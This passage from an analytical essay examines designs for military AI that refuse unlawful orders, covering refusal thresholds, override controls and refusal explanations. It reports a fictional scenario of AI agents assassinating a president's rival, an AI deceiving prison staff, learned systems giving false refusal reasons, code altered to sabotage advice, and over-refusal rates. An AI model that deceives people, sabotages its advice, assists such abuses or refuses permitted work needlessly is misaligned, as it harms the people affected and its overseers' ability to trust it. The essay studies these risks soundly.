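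Grimal and Pollard reach a similar conclusion from the duty to take precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. If an army has software that can check targets more thoroughly than its officers can, the law will sometimes require the army to use it. They argue that if the software can assess whether an attack is lawful, it must also be able to refuse.

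The last step goes too far. The duty to verify a target could require a commander to run the check and take the result seriously, but a warning on his screen would achieve that as well as a refusal would. To justify a refusal, one must also show that commanders would ignore warnings too often, or that some attacks happen too fast for a warning to help. Grimal and Pollard themselves accept that a commander need not use the most careful weapon every time and may save it for a place where it would do more good.

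Designers have to decide whether a machine should refuse every unlawful order or only those that are *manifestly* unlawful. The manifest threshold allows for human limits, since a private under fire cannot research every instruction. Software could hold the full text of the treaties and national manuals, and it has no career or family to protect. Grimal and Pollard conclude that a military AI should act like a military lawyer and refuse unlawful orders even when the illegality is not obvious.

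A simple calculation shows what the threshold depends on once punishment no longer matters. Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, A the cost of carrying out an unlawful order and R the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

pA > (1 − p)R, or equivalently p > R / (A + R)

If carrying out an unlawful order is nine times as bad as refusing a lawful one, the machine should refuse whenever p, the probability that the order is unlawful, is above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. The harm R from refusing a lawful order is small for a strike that can wait an hour, but large if soldiers will die without air support. It would therefore be a mistake to use a single threshold for all orders, or to copy the soldier's threshold without asking why it is high.

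The calculation also treats each order separately, while a military may install the same software in a thousand drones. A soldier who misreads the law affects one unit. A misreading in shared code could make every drone refuse the same lawful order on the same morning, or make every drone carry out the same unlawful one. This is a reason to keep the "manifest" test where lawyers disagree about the law, even though the machine needs no protection from punishment. (A machine may also misjudge the facts, a separate problem that better law books would not solve.)

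### The robot rules of engagement

Grimal and Pollard propose separate "robot rules of engagement" that combine parts of the narrow and wide national tests. Their refusing machine, which they call an "embodied AI", could be a missile that rechecks its target, an unarmed reconnaissance drone or software at a headquarters. It can refuse an order to use force, but unlike an autonomous weapon it cannot choose to use force on its own. It processes an order in four stages:

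1. It authenticates the order. If it cannot confirm that the order is genuine, it refuses.
2. It runs three checks in a continuous loop. Is the target a legitimate military target? Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? Has the attacker taken all practicable precautions to reduce that harm? It refuses if any of these checks fails.
3. It compares the order with the customs of war, human rights law, other treaties and national doctrine, including the rules of engagement. It also looks for signs that the person giving the order acted out of revenge or self-preservation. While doing so, it keeps consulting the first two stages.
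4. It refuses the order, lets it go ahead, or lets it go ahead while repeating the checks.

Refusal comes in three strengths. In passive refusal, the machine tells the commander what it has found and allows a similar order. In active refusal, it rejects the order at once but still accepts similar orders later. In preventative refusal, it rejects the order and also sets up safeguards so that nobody can issue similar ones.

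These rules cover more than Arkin's governor, which checks only the lethal actions of its own robot. Grimal and Pollard's software could also supervise human subordinates and intercept the orders they receive. Repeating the checks also matters, because a school bus may drive up to the target after the commander gives the order.

Grimal and Pollard considered programming machines with each national test as it stands, and rejected the narrowest and the widest. A machine using the narrow test would accept a lawful order that made no sense under the army's own policy. They argue that the wide test would be too rigid because, as they define it, it requires soldiers always to use whatever minimises civilian harm. They imagine an infantryman with one ordinary grenade and one that can check for civilians before it explodes. He is about to enter a crowded district and sensibly wants to save the second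 grenade for it, but the wide test would make him use it now. They also leave out human dignity as a separate test because they consider it undefined and impossible to quantify.

An error in their flowchart shows how easily such rules can be misstated when they are turned into instructions for a machine. At the proportionality step, the machine must refuse if "the value of the target" is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law forbids an attack if the civilian harm, not the target's value, is excessive in relation to that advantage. The article's text makes the intention clear, so a human reader can correct the mistake, but a programmer who copied the flowchart exactly would produce a machine with a meaningless test for proportionality.

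### An unlawful order and an ambiguous one

Suppose a naval drone has sunk an enemy patrol boat, and its commander orders it to fire on the sailors clinging to the wreckage. The Second Geneva Convention protects shipwrecked members of armed forces, so the order is manifestly unlawful.

The drone authenticates the order because it does come from the commander. The order may also pass the second stage. If the distinction check only separates combatants from civilians, the sailors count as combatants, and with no civilians nearby, the order passes the proportionality and precautions checks too. Only the third stage, which compares the order with treaties, could then stop it. A better distinction check would also test whether the sailors are out of the fight, much as Arkin's governor has a branch for targets who are wounded or have surrendered.

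Skipping the third stage would therefore be dangerous. Yet Grimal and Pollard suggest, in their example of an aerial dogfight, that this stage might be unnecessary when events move very quickly. Skipping it may be reasonable against an armed jet, but the software would first have to distinguish that case from one involving shipwrecked sailors, whom the stage protects.

Such orders have been given. Arkin and colleagues describe video footage, titled "Apache Rules the Night", in which a helicopter fires on three insurgents planting an improvised bomb. Two die and one is wounded, and the pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man.

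In the case of the sailors, a passive refusal would let the commander repeat the order, so the drone should at least reject it outright. A preventative refusal would also stop him from trying again in different words, but someone has to define which orders count as similar. If the definition covers any attack on that crew, the drone would refuse to fire on the sailors even after they had climbed aboard another warship and manned its guns.

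Grimal and Pollard imagine a humanoid robot given an ambiguous order to secure a block full of enemy fighters and find out about a suspected attack "by any means necessary". They treat this as two orders. The robot puts the first, securing the block, through the usual checks. For the second, it should ask what the phrase means and, if nobody can answer, read it as "by any *lawful* means". It can then question prisoners but must refuse to torture them. Refusing one method is often better than refusing the whole order, because the lawful part of the mission can continue.

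Grimal and Pollard then ask what should happen if military doctrine permits the torture. Under President George W. Bush, the US government adopted a very narrow definition of torture and argued that its interrogation methods did not cause enough pain to qualify. They answer that treaties outrank doctrine, so doctrine may help to interpret a treaty but may not weaken it. But the government claimed to be interpreting the treaty. Ranking treaties above doctrine does not settle a dispute about what a treaty means, so somebody has to decide which interpretation goes into the machine.

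### Nuclear launch

Grimal and Pollard's most extreme scenario is a war between two nuclear powers. The president of one orders a nuclear strike, and headquarters passes it on to a submarine commander and a general in charge of two or more launch sites. Then all communications fail. The submarine commander might decide to hold fire while the general launches, and nobody could recall the order.

They would place the refusing machine as high in the chain of command as possible. It might even be the "football", the briefcase that travels with the American president so that he can authorise a launch. An AI could also replace one of the two people who must verify an American launch order at each step. But a machine on the submarine would have to rely on whatever information it had before communications failed.

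The legal checks do not rule out every nuclear strike. A missile base is a military target, and the International Court of Justice did not hold in 1996 that every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. Grimal and Pollard suggest that a launch might pass the proportionality check if strategic command has authorised it together with all of the expected civilian deaths. This defeats the purpose of the check, because leaders can authorise disproportionate deaths. Their test of precautions is more useful. If conventional weapons would achieve a similar result, the machine should block the launch, at least until it has more information.

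They recommend only a passive refusal for nuclear orders, as "a word of caution" to the commander. They reason that people will keep making strategic decisions, and they doubt that states would install a machine that could prevent a launch. Their reasoning is probably realistic, and a passive refusal avoids the risk of software disabling a deterrent by mistake. But it also means that their machine has the least power to stop an unlawful order when obeying it would kill the most people.

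### Should the machine look for revenge or fear?

Grimal and Pollard would also have the machine refuse some lawful orders, if the commander seems to be acting out of revenge, fear or another human failing. One sign they mention is an order that is legal but departs from the rules of engagement for that kind of target. They do not propose reading faces or voices.

A departure from the rules is weak evidence of motive. The commander may be angry, but he may also face a new situation, have better intelligence or be working from badly written rules. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 orders are acts of revenge, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 495 innocent orders, so about 85% of its refusals would be mistaken. These numbers are invented, but any detector of something rare has this problem unless its false alarms are even rarer.

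A bad motive doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful. A captain who hates the enemy may order a strike on a tank in an empty field, and a machine that refused would only help the tank's crew. Fear is an even worse ground for refusal. Soldiers who call for air support while surrounded are usually afraid, with good reason. Grimal and Pollard concede that their checks might slightly increase the danger to a pilot.

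Emotion matters legally when it distorts a judgement, for example when an angry commander exaggerates a target's importance to justify civilian deaths. The machine can check that judgement directly by assessing what the strike would achieve and whether another weapon would do. An unusual order could reasonably trigger a review by another officer. Even Grimal and Pollard acknowledge, in the nuclear scenario, that a machine on a submarine could not easily tell whether the president was ill or being blackmailed.

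### Orders against a state's own citizens

A governor that contains only the laws of war may have nothing to check when a president orders troops to arrest the opposition. The relevant rules are in the constitution and criminal law, and much of the harm involves no weapon.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) discuss AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, including hacking, intelligence work and operating military drones. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its principal and considers the law only to keep the principal out of trouble. In one of their fictional scenarios, set in 2032, an American president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her election rival, an order that a human soldier would have had a duty to disobey. The agents study his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign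 bus, steer it off a bridge and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

They argue that an aspiring dictator currently needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse. Replacing these people with loyal machines would remove this protection. It would also remove the fear of punishment, because a machine cannot go to prison and the president may have immunity. (American lawyers dispute how far presidential immunity extends after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling.) To support their argument, they cite *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which is about how a small group could use AI to seize power.

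O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to give AI agents duties and to require that they be designed to rigorously follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the central innovation as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Agents that could not be shown to follow the law would be ineligible for certain government roles, much as a criminal record can keep a person out of the armed forces. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents follow the law before giving them any power, and that agents must obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

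The design has to do more than ensure that illegal acts leave the agent's principal worse off. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who obeys the law only when he expects to be worse off for breaking it. An agent built that way would break the law whenever it calculated that nobody would find out. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to model the agent on someone who accepts the law as a guide to conduct, whether or not a machine can have that attitude.

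This would extend refusal well beyond weapons. In another of their examples, an AI that runs a prison tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Arkin's governor would not block this because nobody fires a weapon, but a law-following agent would have to refrain from it.

The simplest objection is that lawyers disagree and software makes legal mistakes. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars who discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025 also asked whether an agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose. They worried that automatic obedience could enforce minor rules far more strictly than legislators intended. An agent might also learn to refuse requests from men more often than from women, because men commit more violent crime. These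 worries matter more for everyday regulation than for an order to murder a senator, which is illegal on any reading of the law.

A carefully planned coup is harder to handle, because its leaders may make their orders look legal. They might declare an emergency, obtain a favourable court ruling or claim that the election result is invalid. If two people claim to be the lawful president, an agent has to decide whose orders count before it can obey the law. The plotters could also divide the work so that one agent tracks a bus for "security" and another tests the bus's software for "vulnerabilities". Neither task looks criminal to an agent that can't see the whole plan.

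Human soldiers also refuse orders for reasons unrelated to law. A conscript may not fire on a crowd because his sister could be in it, even if an emergency decree permits him to shoot. Law-following machines would therefore restore only part of the protection that a government loses when it replaces its soldiers. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping AI agents out of government or severely limiting their use. They take no strong position on it, but are sceptical of a broad ban because agents could also improve public services. That argument is stronger for tax offices than for armed drones in the capital, where the danger of a coup is greater and slower administration would be an acceptable drawback.

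### Law, rules of engagement or a moral theory?

In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons for using law instead of morality as the standard. Laws come from elected legislatures, so they are a more legitimate constraint than a company's moral views. Laws also appear in a short list of authoritative sources, tend to be more precise than moral principles, and can be interpreted by courts when people dispute their meaning.

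All four advantages are weaker in war. No world legislature passes the laws of war, "excessive" civilian harm is not precisely defined, and no court will rule on a strike before it happens. Still, states have agreed to these laws, as they never have to a moral theory, and soldiers already train with them.

Rules of engagement are more specific than the law and quicker to change, but the people who write them also give the orders that the machine is supposed to check. The rules should therefore only narrow what the machine may do. It may carry out an order only if both the law and the rules allow the action. A commander could then change the rules to forbid a lawful attack, but not to authorise an unlawful one.

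A moral theory could help a machine identify orders that are lawful but wrong, though it could also make the machine refuse less often. A utilitarian machine, which would choose the action it expected to have the best overall outcome, might calculate that killing ten prisoners would shorten a battle and save a hundred lives. Arkin and colleagues want to exclude such reasoning. Following Walzer, they want robots to obey the laws of war whatever the consequences, and humans to make any decision to set those laws aside in an imminent catastrophe.

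The people who write the rules can still apply moral judgement. A general who thinks drones should not attack funerals can ban such attacks in the rules of engagement, so the machine does not need to work out why they are wrong. This works only if the general has such scruples. If he is planning a massacre himself, the victims' protection depends on the rules he cannot rewrite.

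## How does the machine explain a refusal?

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rules forbade it to the robot's planning software and to the operator. The planner needs only each rule's logical form, which shows what would have to change for the attack to be allowed. If the target is a tank beside a museum, for example, the drone could wait until the tank drives away. The operator gets the readable parts of each rule's record, which are its two descriptions and its legal origin.

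### From the stored rule to a message

Arkin and colleagues also want the operator to be able to ask for more detail, including expert opinions on similar cases and a restatement of the law itself. For the tank beside the museum, the messages would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the operator would read |
|---|---|
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
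| Full description | The law prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science |
| Legal text | Armies must spare such buildings as far as possible, provided that nobody is using them for military purposes |

The last row paraphrases Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations, an agreement on land warfare, because the governor's full description closely follows its wording. The description omits two qualifications in the article. If enemy gunners are firing from the museum's roof, the building may have lost its protection, but the governor would still refuse because it tests only whether the target is near the museum. An operator who reads as far as the legal text might notice that this refusal is mistaken.

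People write all of these texts before the mission, so the texts cannot include the facts of a particular refusal. The operator also needs to know which building the refusal concerns, how far it is from the tank and how old the map is. "City museum, 80 metres from target, map from March" would often help more than another paragraph of law, because the operator can compare it with the camera image.

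If the governor refuses because no obligation applies, as with a lone tank on a mission against convoys, the operator needs a different message. Arkin and colleagues provide for a warning that the current mission contains no obligation to fire. The attack may still be lawful, and a commander can add such an obligation by amending the mission's rules. If a prohibition applies, the operator should look for another target or another way to attack. An operator who reads only "attack refused" can't tell whether to seek an amendment or change the plan of attack.

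The other two conditions for an attack have no stored explanation, because the prototype tests them with numbers. Designers would have to build those messages from the numbers, such as "certainty 0.82, minimum 0.90". A refusal based on proportionality is the hardest to explain, since the search may reject hundreds of release positions for different reasons. A useful message might describe the least harmful attack the search found and how far it exceeded the limit.

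### Refusing a spoken instruction

A robot that takes instructions from people may refuse them for different reasons. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a nurse robot that cannot bring a patient water, a cleaning robot that leaves a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor, and an assistant robot that will not bring beer to an alcoholic. The person who gave the order should react differently in each case, so a refusal without a reason is not very useful.

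Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe software they built at Tufts University to choose among such reasons. (When Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No* raised the subject of illegal military orders, Briggs pointed to Arkin's research.) They list five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. The right-hand column adds a military example of each:

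| Condition | Question | Possible refusal by an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do this? | No procedure for dropping mines |
| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | No missiles left |
| Goal priority and timing | Can it do this now? | Escorting a convoy until 14:00 |
| Social role and obligation | Does its role oblige it to? | Speaker does not command this aircraft |
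| Normative permissibility | Would this violate a norm? | Target is a hospital |

The software first checks whether the robot has a procedure for the task. If not, the robot says that it doesn't know how. It then decides whether to adopt the task as a goal, using this rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot α adopts the goal φ if it is obligated to do φ and has no permission not to. A superior's wish creates an obligation for ordinary goals, but only an administrator can create one for certain goals, much as Arkin's governor requires special permission for changes to its laws of war. If φ might harm anyone, including the robot, every agent has permission not to do it. A weapon could not use this safety rule unchanged, because it would block every attack. Finally, the robot attempts the task and reports the cause if the attempt fails. The robot states the first failed check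 as its reason.

In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands at an edge, and a person tells it to walk forward. The robot has a procedure for walking, the speaker has authority and the robot has no information about the edge yet, so it adopts the goal. The walking procedure switches on the sonar, detects no surface ahead and stops. The robot replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the order, the robot has already stored the belief that there is no surface ahead. The software infers that walking could harm the robot, rejects the goal without trying it, and has the robot say, "But, it is unsafe." The person then promises to catch the robot. The promise counts as an exception to the rule about edges, so the robot agrees, and it walks forward when it is next ordered to.

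Suppose an officer orders a drone with this software to strike a house. Its camera detects children at the door, and it refuses because civilians are present. When the officer repeats the order, the drone replies that the strike would be unlawful. He says the children have left, the drone accepts this as an exception, and it fires when he gives the order again. The officer may have better information than the drone, in which case the conversation has corrected a mistaken refusal. But the walking robot never verified the promise to catch it, and a drone that accepted its commander's word without checking would attack the children if he lied. Arkin's governor would use the officer's remark only if someone entered it as outside intelligence.

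The order of the checks matters too. If a drone has no missiles left and an officer tells it to bomb a hospital, he may rearm it and try again if its refusal mentions only the missiles. Jackson, Wen and Williams argue in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) that a robot should sometimes object on moral grounds even when inability is the more immediate obstacle, so that it does not seem to condone the request. A military machine could run all its checks before answering and put any legal objection first.

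Briggs and Scheutz present their videos as a proof of concept. They hand-wrote the lookup that turns some failed checks into explanations, and left systematic testing for later. They also showed the robot refusing because the speaker lacked the right relationship to it.

### How people react to a refusal

Scheutz's laboratory has tested whether objections like these change people's minds. Participants watched a Nao robot finish the red one of three drink-can towers and express pride in it. They then had to have the robot knock down at least one tower, and the experimenters told them that more would be better. When first ordered to topple the red tower, the robot objected that it had just built it. At the second order it pleaded that it had worked hard on the tower, and at the third it said "Please, no" and knelt with its head in its hands, sobbing. It obeyed the fourth order. An experimenter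 controlled the robot remotely, so these studies test human reactions and not the software described above.

Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report in *When Robots Object* that about half of the participants who met such protests in the first experiment spared the red tower, while nobody did in a comparison group whose robot did not protest. Their own study compared spoken protests with text on a laptop screen, using 42 Tufts students after excluding 11 others because of technical faults. Eight of the 21 students who heard the protests spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers still interpret a further analysis as suggesting that speech makes people slightly more hesitant, although more students spared the tower after reading the protests than after hearing them.

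The robot's appearance also seems to matter little. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) found no significant effect of a humanoid appearance on how people treated the robot. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports that, across these experiments, about a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests.

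The result for written protests is the most relevant to a governor, because its messages would appear on a screen. But the robot appealed to the students' sympathy, whereas a governor would raise a legal objection. The students also had no commander waiting for results and no comrades in danger. Even without these pressures, 23 of the 42 kept giving the order until the robot obeyed, which suggests that a weapon that only protests a few times before obeying may not stop its operator.

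Jackson, Wen and Williams studied the wording of refusals, under a contract with the US Army Research Laboratory. They recruited 60 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed the answers of 58. The participants watched videos in which a robot teaches two people the board game Battleship. When one player leaves the room, the other asks the robot to give a hint or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. The robot responds with a polite question, such as whether the player should really be asking this, or with a rebuke. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

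Participants judged the robot's harshness appropriate only when it matched the seriousness of the request. They found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and there was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. The robot became significantly less likeable only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint. Briggs and colleagues conclude in their 2021 article that a robot in doubt may do better to choose the milder wording, at least if the aim is for people to like the robot.

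That advice suits a robot that teaches board games better than one that carries missiles. An officer who orders an attack on a hospital needs to understand at once that the drone will not fire, and he could easily mistake a polite question for a request to confirm the order. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, describe a similar problem in robots that automatically ask for clarification of ambiguous instructions. If an officer says "shoot the prisoner" and the robot asks which one, it implies that it is willing to shoot a prisoner. They warn that such questions can misrepresent what the robot would do and weaken people's moral norms. The software should therefore check whether any reading of the order is lawful before it asks which reading the speaker means.

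Later work supports giving a reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways language models decline requests, cites research in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than denials that informed or redirected them. A drone that refuses to attack a tank near a museum might add that it could attack lawfully once the tank has moved away.

How often a machine refuses probably also affects whether people read its reasons. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares simulated robots that receive unsafe commands. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule that refused risky commands reduced this to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, of which 91% were justified. A robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, had an unsafe rate of 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode and only 78% of those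 refusals were justified. That is about four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with one under the simple rule. An operator who sees several mistaken refusals on every mission may start to dismiss the messages unread.

The tower and wording studies recruited students and online volunteers, not soldiers or drone operators. Soldiers have more practice at weighing legal objections but are also under more pressure to complete the mission, so it is hard to predict whether they would back down more or less often. Briggs and colleagues also expect a strongly worded refusal to be less effective when the person giving the order has a higher status than the robot, as a commander always would.

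### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives actually caused the decision. One way to test this is to remove the stated reason, leave everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. If the governor gives a nearby museum as its reason for refusing to attack a tank, it should allow the attack when the tank is moved away from the museum, unless another prohibition applies. The tank might also be outside the kill zone, for example, so the governor should report every prohibition that applies.

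A rule-based governor can pass this test because it can cite the rule that blocked the attack. However, its explanations are less faithful than they seem, because the governor does not use the rules' text descriptions to decide. In the cemetery test, an operator who opened the full description would have read about attacks on buildings for religion, art and science, when the governor had refused because the soldiers were near a cemetery. The short description is closer to the truth because it mentions proximity. If a programmer changed a rule's logical form without updating the text, the governor could give a plausible but false reason for every refusal under that rule. Generating the text from the logical form would prevent this, though the result might be awkward to read.

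A faithful explanation can also be based on false information. For example, "Target near a hospital" may be exactly why the governor refused, even if the hospital closed last year.

Learned systems have a more basic problem. As Briggs and colleagues point out in their 2021 article, a robot that learns how to act from human behaviour or guidance, without explicit norms, can't justify a decision by citing one. Designers could train it to produce an explanation with each refusal, but that explanation might not describe what caused the refusal. The training reward in *When Robots Say No* includes a small bonus for explanations, but the bonus may not depend on whether they are truthful.

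Suppose a neural network learned to refuse from old strike footage in which most of the villages were in fog. It might refuse to fire at a foggy hillside and give "civilians nearby" as the reason. The operator would look for civilians, find none and assume the network had been cautious. On a clear day, the same network might permit an attack on a village. Engineers could discover the flaw by testing the network on the same scenes with and without fog, but the operator can't run such a test during a mission.

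Arkin and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping neural networks and similar machine learning out of the ethical components. Only the adaptor can change the explicit rules, and the plan is to make such changes between missions and explain them to the operator before the next one. A rule-based governor could still supervise a learned controller, because it only has to explain its own refusals.

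### Explanations in combat

The first paragraph of Article 27 is about 50 words long and takes around 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A convoy driving at 60 km/h covers 200 metres in that time. It may have moved away from the museum before the operator finishes reading, and the governor would then give a different result for a new proposal. Few people would open the deeper levels of the explanation in such a situation, so the first line has to contain the decisive fact.

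Arkin and colleagues have the operator do much of the reading before the flight. The responsibility advisor shows each of the mission's obligations, any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, related news stories and the applicable law. The short description may then be enough during the mission. In their published test of this interface, an experimenter posed as a naive user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The test checked only whether the software worked. Experiments on whether advised users obey the law more often were still under way.

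A clear explanation can also be too convincing. If the drone's map still shows a museum in a building that is now an arms depot, "prohibited by the laws of war" sounds final, and an operator may give up a lawful attack that would have protected a nearby unit. Software that people trust can also be programmed to mislead them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, programmed a Nao robot to help a player choose the correct one of two buttons by pointing to it whenever the player headed for the wrong one. When they changed one line of code so that the robot selected bad outcomes for the player, it pointed to the wrong button instead. The player was a second Nao that always followed the advice, so the experiment did not test how easily people are fooled. It does show that a very small change in code can turn good advice into sabotage, and an operator who sees only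 the advice might not notice. Messages that include facts the operator can check, such as the building's name and the date of the map, offer some protection against both problems.

A commander can use the same facts to get a bad order through. If the governor reports that civilian harm is too high for a target of importance 2, he can raise the importance to 3. If it cites a clinic, he can have the clinic taken off the map or claim that the staff have left. An honest commander who knows that the clinic is empty would do much the same, so the software cannot distinguish honest commanders from dishonest ones by their requests. Hiding the reason would stop some abuse but would also prevent honest commanders from correcting the machine's mistakes. A better safeguard is to show the reason but require a fresh sensor reading or a second person's confirmation before anyone changes the data behind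 it.

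## How can an operator overrule the governor?

An operator who thinks a refusal is wrong can correct the data behind it or order the weapon to fire anyway. Arkin and colleagues route orders to fire through the responsibility advisor, the interface where he must also accept the mission's rules before launch. Their design lets him stop the weapon easily but makes it hard to force a shot, and they consider leaving out that override altogether.

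### From login to launch

The prototype advisor runs in MissionLab, where the group also tested the governor. It takes the operator through five steps:

1. He enters his name, his military ID number and the date of his latest training. The software checks these against a military network (in the prototype, a separate server stood in for it) and lets only authorised people continue.
2. He picks a mission from a library. His commander has already approved every mission in it, and he can compare missions, read their histories or rehearse one in simulation.
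3. The advisor shows the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain text. He clicks a box to confirm that he knows each one, and then sees related cases from the news, each with a summary, the laws that apply and a relevance rating.
4. He does the same for any prohibitions that are new or have changed since his training.
5. He types his name to accept responsibility for the mission. The advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor, and the mission can begin.

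The operator reviews every obligation but only some of the prohibitions. The obligations are specific to the mission and provide the machine's only authority to attack, while he is supposed to have learned the permanent prohibitions in training. Leaving those out keeps the list short, but unless the rule on cultural property has changed, an operator who trained a year ago and has forgotten it will get no reminder until the governor refuses a shot.

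Arkin and colleagues want the explanations to cover why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies combatants and how it works out a proportionate response. In their full design, the operator also has to read and acknowledge the opinions of expert ethicists on similar past missions.

Clicking to accept a rule is weak evidence that an operator has understood it. An operator in a hurry could confirm ten obligations in twenty seconds. The advisor could instead test him on what the drone would do in a sample case, such as a convoy parked outside a hospital, and stop if he answered incorrectly. The published design has no such test, so its record shows only that the operator was shown the rules and accepted them.

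### Stopping a shot and forcing one

During the mission, the operator can overrule the governor in either direction, but the two commands have very different requirements:

| | Negative override | Positive override |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The weapon cannot fire, although the governor permits it | The weapon can fire, although the governor refuses |
| Who can issue it | One operator, from his console | Two authorised people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior |
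| Reading beforehand | None required | An explanation of each violated rule, with expert opinions and the text of the law on request |
| Confirmation | A single command | A tick for each violated rule, and a separate message from each person |
| Notice to others | None specified | An automatic message to higher authorities and lawyers |

Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the negative override is "like a big red button". The operator can use it to cancel one obligation or all of them, so he could stop the drone from attacking convoys and still let it attack tanks. The advisor is meant to tell him which obligations he is neglecting, but the override takes effect whether or not he has read the message.

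The two-person requirement for a positive override comes from safety rules for unmanned systems that a joint government and industry initiative drew up in 2007. Those rules require two different people to each send a validated message, in the right order, and neither message may come from the platform that launches the weapon. A software fault on the drone therefore cannot supply either message, and an officer acting alone cannot issue the override.

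A two-key requirement offers less protection when both people agree. In the Apache helicopter footage that Arkin and colleagues use as a test case, somebody instructs the pilot to kill a wounded man, so at least two people were already involved in the decision. A superior who wants an unlawful attack can also order his subordinate to turn the other key. The subordinate has a duty to refuse if the order is manifestly unlawful, but the governor was supposed to help when people fail in that duty. Giving one key to a military lawyer outside the chain of command would make the two judgements more independent but would slow the decision.

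In the actual design, the software logs an override and notifies legal counsel only once it is in force, so the lawyers can investigate the attack but not block it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped this review would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. That seems plausible if the soldiers expect to be prosecuted, but much less so if their government approves of what they are doing. Under the 2009 paper's design, the message would also go to international authorities, but few governments seem likely to agree to report their own possible war crimes automatically.

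The paper is less clear about what a positive override switches off. In one description, the operator and his superior remove particular prohibitions and leave the others active. In another, they reverse the governor's final verdict. Arkin and colleagues treat these as functionally equivalent, but they can lead to different results. Suppose the two want to destroy a tank beside a museum. If they remove only the prohibition on attacking cultural property, the governor still checks whether the attack would damage a hospital or kill too many civilians. If they reverse the verdict, none of those checks can stop the shot, even if a bus full of passengers pulls up next to the tank.

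Removing individual rules is safer, but it doesn't work for every refusal. When the governor refuses because the identification is too uncertain or the expected harm is too high, there is no prohibition to remove. The designers would need a separate procedure for those refusals, and it should probably be stricter, because firing at something the machine cannot identify could easily kill civilians. The designers would also have to decide when an override expires, since the paper sets no limit on its duration or on the number of shots.

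Arkin and colleagues add a safeguard for when a human directly controls the weapon. The software keeps checking the rules, and if an attack would violate one, the operator needs a "two-trigger" pull. He gets a short warning before he can fire, and firing after it confirms his responsibility. The warning would help in the case of the bus, since the operator might not have noticed the bus.

However, the same person can pull the trigger both times. If he can take direct control without a second key, he can avoid the two-person rule by flying the drone himself. Taking control of the weapons should therefore count as a positive override whenever the governor would refuse. The experiments with the drink-can towers also suggest that a warning may not stop many attacks if the operator is free to continue.

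### Why have a positive override at all?

Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the positive override, and write that it may be wise to omit it so that operators have no opportunity to violate the laws of war. Even without the override, the governor could still permit an unlawful attack by mistake, so they aren't quite right to say that the system could then only err on the side of not firing.

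Arkin and colleagues base their case for keeping the override on Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. Walzer describes four attitudes to the laws of war. People may ignore the laws when a utilitarian calculation favours doing so, or let the laws erode because their cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less. They may obey the laws whatever the consequences, or they may override them only when facing an "imminent catastrophe". Arkin and colleagues reserve that last option for humans.

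In the passage that Arkin and colleagues quote, Walzer writes that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". In his view, a leader who breaks the law may have had no real choice, but he has still wronged people and has to live with the guilt. Arkin and colleagues conclude that the decision belongs to a human commander or statesman, and that the machine's job is to warn him of the consequences.

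This argument supports a much narrower override than the one they designed. Walzer's best-known example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed possible. An operator who wants to bomb soldiers at a funeral faces nothing comparable, and neither does a platoon in serious trouble, which is common in war. Yet the design would ideally give the keys to the operator and his immediate superior, who may both be quite junior. They must confirm that they understand which rules they are breaking, but they don't have to say what catastrophe they expect to prevent. Under Walzer's argument, officials near the top of the government would have to hold the keys, and whoever used them would have to state the emergency. Such an override would be useless for most battlefield decisions, which is roughly what his argument implies.

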